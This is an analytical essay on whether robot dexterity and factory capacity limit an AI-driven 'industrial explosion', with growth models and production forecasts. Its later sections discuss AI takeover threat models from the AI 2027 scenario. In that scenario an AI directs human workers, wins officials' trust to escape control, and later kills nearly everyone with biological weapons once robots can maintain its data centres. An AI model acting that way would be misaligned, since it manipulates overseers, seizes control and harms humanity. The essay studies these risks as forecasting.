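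### Are their bodies good enough?

Newman doubts that better software would be enough, because no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human hand. Some robot hands have as many as 27 directions of movement, slightly more than a human hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a fingertip, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use.

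Binder replies that simple hands can do a lot under intelligent control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers operated by a cable. The hook has no sense of touch, though its user can feel some of the force through the cable. Factories could also mount tools directly on robot arms, without the need for a hand.

Both are probably right about different jobs. Engineers can design a new factory around its machines, but kitchens and old power stations were built for human hands. Hurst's estimate that robots will need ten years before they can do useful work in homes is therefore weak evidence about factories. It is also a forecast of what human engineers will achieve. A superhuman AI could design better hands and sensors, though it would still have to build them and test how long they last.

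### How fast could production grow?

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West, though converting a car plant can take under a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in their analysis needs six, so current supply limits production to about 500,000 a year.

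They also estimate the speed from historical examples. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production grew faster, at 4.65-fold a year, but building that industry still took four years.

Several forecasts make quite different assumptions about who or what would run the expansion. In one of them, AI 2027, a misaligned AI takes over the world.

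| Forecast | Assumption | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | the market keeps developing | over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | demand jumps at the end of 2027, and people manage the expansion | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by late 2030, perhaps 5 to 10 million |
| Binder | AI can do all human cognitive work | tens of millions of robots within a few years |
| AI 2027 | a superintelligence directs the factories in 2028 | 1 million robots a month by the end of 2028 |

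The AI 2027 figure is the hardest to believe. Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 if current trends continue but slow somewhat. If most of the robots in the scenario were as complex as humanoids, production would have to grow 60-fold in a year, and new factories would take at least six months of that year to open. But the scenario doesn't specify the kind of robot, and simpler ones would be much easier to build. A superintelligence might also design robots that don't need scarce parts. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out that possibility, so their numbers aren't an upper limit.

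Cost is unlikely to limit production for long if the robots work well. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. A robot that worked half as fast for 20 hours a day would take 100 days, though repairs, electricity and computing would lengthen that. Cost is still a hurdle to the widespread use of Agility's robots, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026).

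### An economy that builds its own workers

Robots that could build more robots would make growth much faster. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought call this an industrial explosion. Binder estimates its speed from US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another. In its simplest form, the calculation looks for the growth rate g at which

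x = Ax + gKx

Here x is the yearly output of each industry, Ax is what the industries use up, including worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at rate g. With a single industry, A and K are ordinary numbers. If it used up half of its output and needed 70 cents' worth of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, g would be 0.5/0.7, or about 71% a year. Output would double in about a year (ln 2/0.71 ≈ 0.97).

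Binder's calculation from the real tables also gives a doubling time of roughly one year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be no one to staff the new factories. Growth would start more slowly because few autonomous robots exist. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

AI 2027 also arrives at a doubling time of about a year, partly because a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling times of a week, as well as the limits that natural resources would impose.

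These calculations are reasonable estimates of how fast robots could multiply if they were physically capable, but the equation has no term for motor skill. If robots worked only half as well as a human electrician, or needed constant repairs, growth would be slower, and some industries might not run at all.

Even one country's lead could matter a great deal. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its production every year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would produce as much as all other countries combined in about two years. China has an advantage because it builds factories quickly and makes most of the world's humanoids. In one branch of the 2025 scenario *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, China wins a war fought mainly with drones and robots because its industry grows faster than America's.

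### People as an AI's hands

An AI doesn't need motor skills of its own if people will do the physical work. In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-5 directs construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them in detail how to build its factories. The workers, attracted by very high pay, already know how to hold a drill and climb a ladder, so Agent-5 only has to know what they should build. Davidson and MacAskill likewise expect AI-directed human labour to be the first phase of an industrial explosion, before machines can reproduce themselves.

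Making humanoid robots at scale could take fairly few people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million a year would take about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Many more would have to make the parts, but a large company could still employ that many people.

People can also refuse, go on strike or tell the authorities, so an AI that relied on them would need money, authority or trust. In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains trust by giving politicians and officials excellent advice. AI 2027 claims the scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control by the end of 2027, before the robot factories exist.

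Superhuman reasoning could therefore be dangerous even if robots remained clumsy. Anyone who expects this clumsiness to prevent an AI takeover would also have to explain why the AI couldn't get enough people to help, knowingly or not.

### Running the world without people

An AI would need much more to survive without people than it would if it could direct them. It would have to keep its own computers running, which requires power stations, mines, chip factories and the machines that maintain them.

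Binder considers what would happen if robots could do 19 out of every 20 tasks. He argues that this would hardly slow growth at first, because all the workers could move to the remaining task and production could grow 20-fold before running short of them. If every task is essential, we can write total output as

Y = min(q₁, q₂, …, q₂₀)

where each q is the output that the work done on one task would allow. With everyone working on the last task, q₂₀ can rise 20-fold. With no people at all, q₂₀ is zero, and so is Y. An inability that barely matters while people are around could stop the whole economy once they are gone, unless the AI had redesigned production to avoid that task or stored enough spare parts.

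An AI that relied on robots for repairs would need them to be very reliable. Suppose each of its machines needs one repair a month, and the robots fail at 1% of these repairs in ways only a person could fix. The AI would then lose 1% of its machines every month. Half would be gone in under six years unless its factories, which would also be losing machines, could replace them.

But such an economy could do without some of the hardest work. It would need no cooks, nurses or babysitters, and could build its factories to suit robots. Binder expects its workforce to be mostly robot arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and arms on mobile bases. These machines would still have to handle breakdowns nobody planned for, where today's robots are weakest.

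In AI 2027, the AI waits until 2030, when robots already run a large economy of their own, to kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. If it had done so in early 2028, it would have had nobody to maintain its data centres. An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep them alive, but they may no longer be in charge. In the scenario, people keep building factories for more than a year after losing control.
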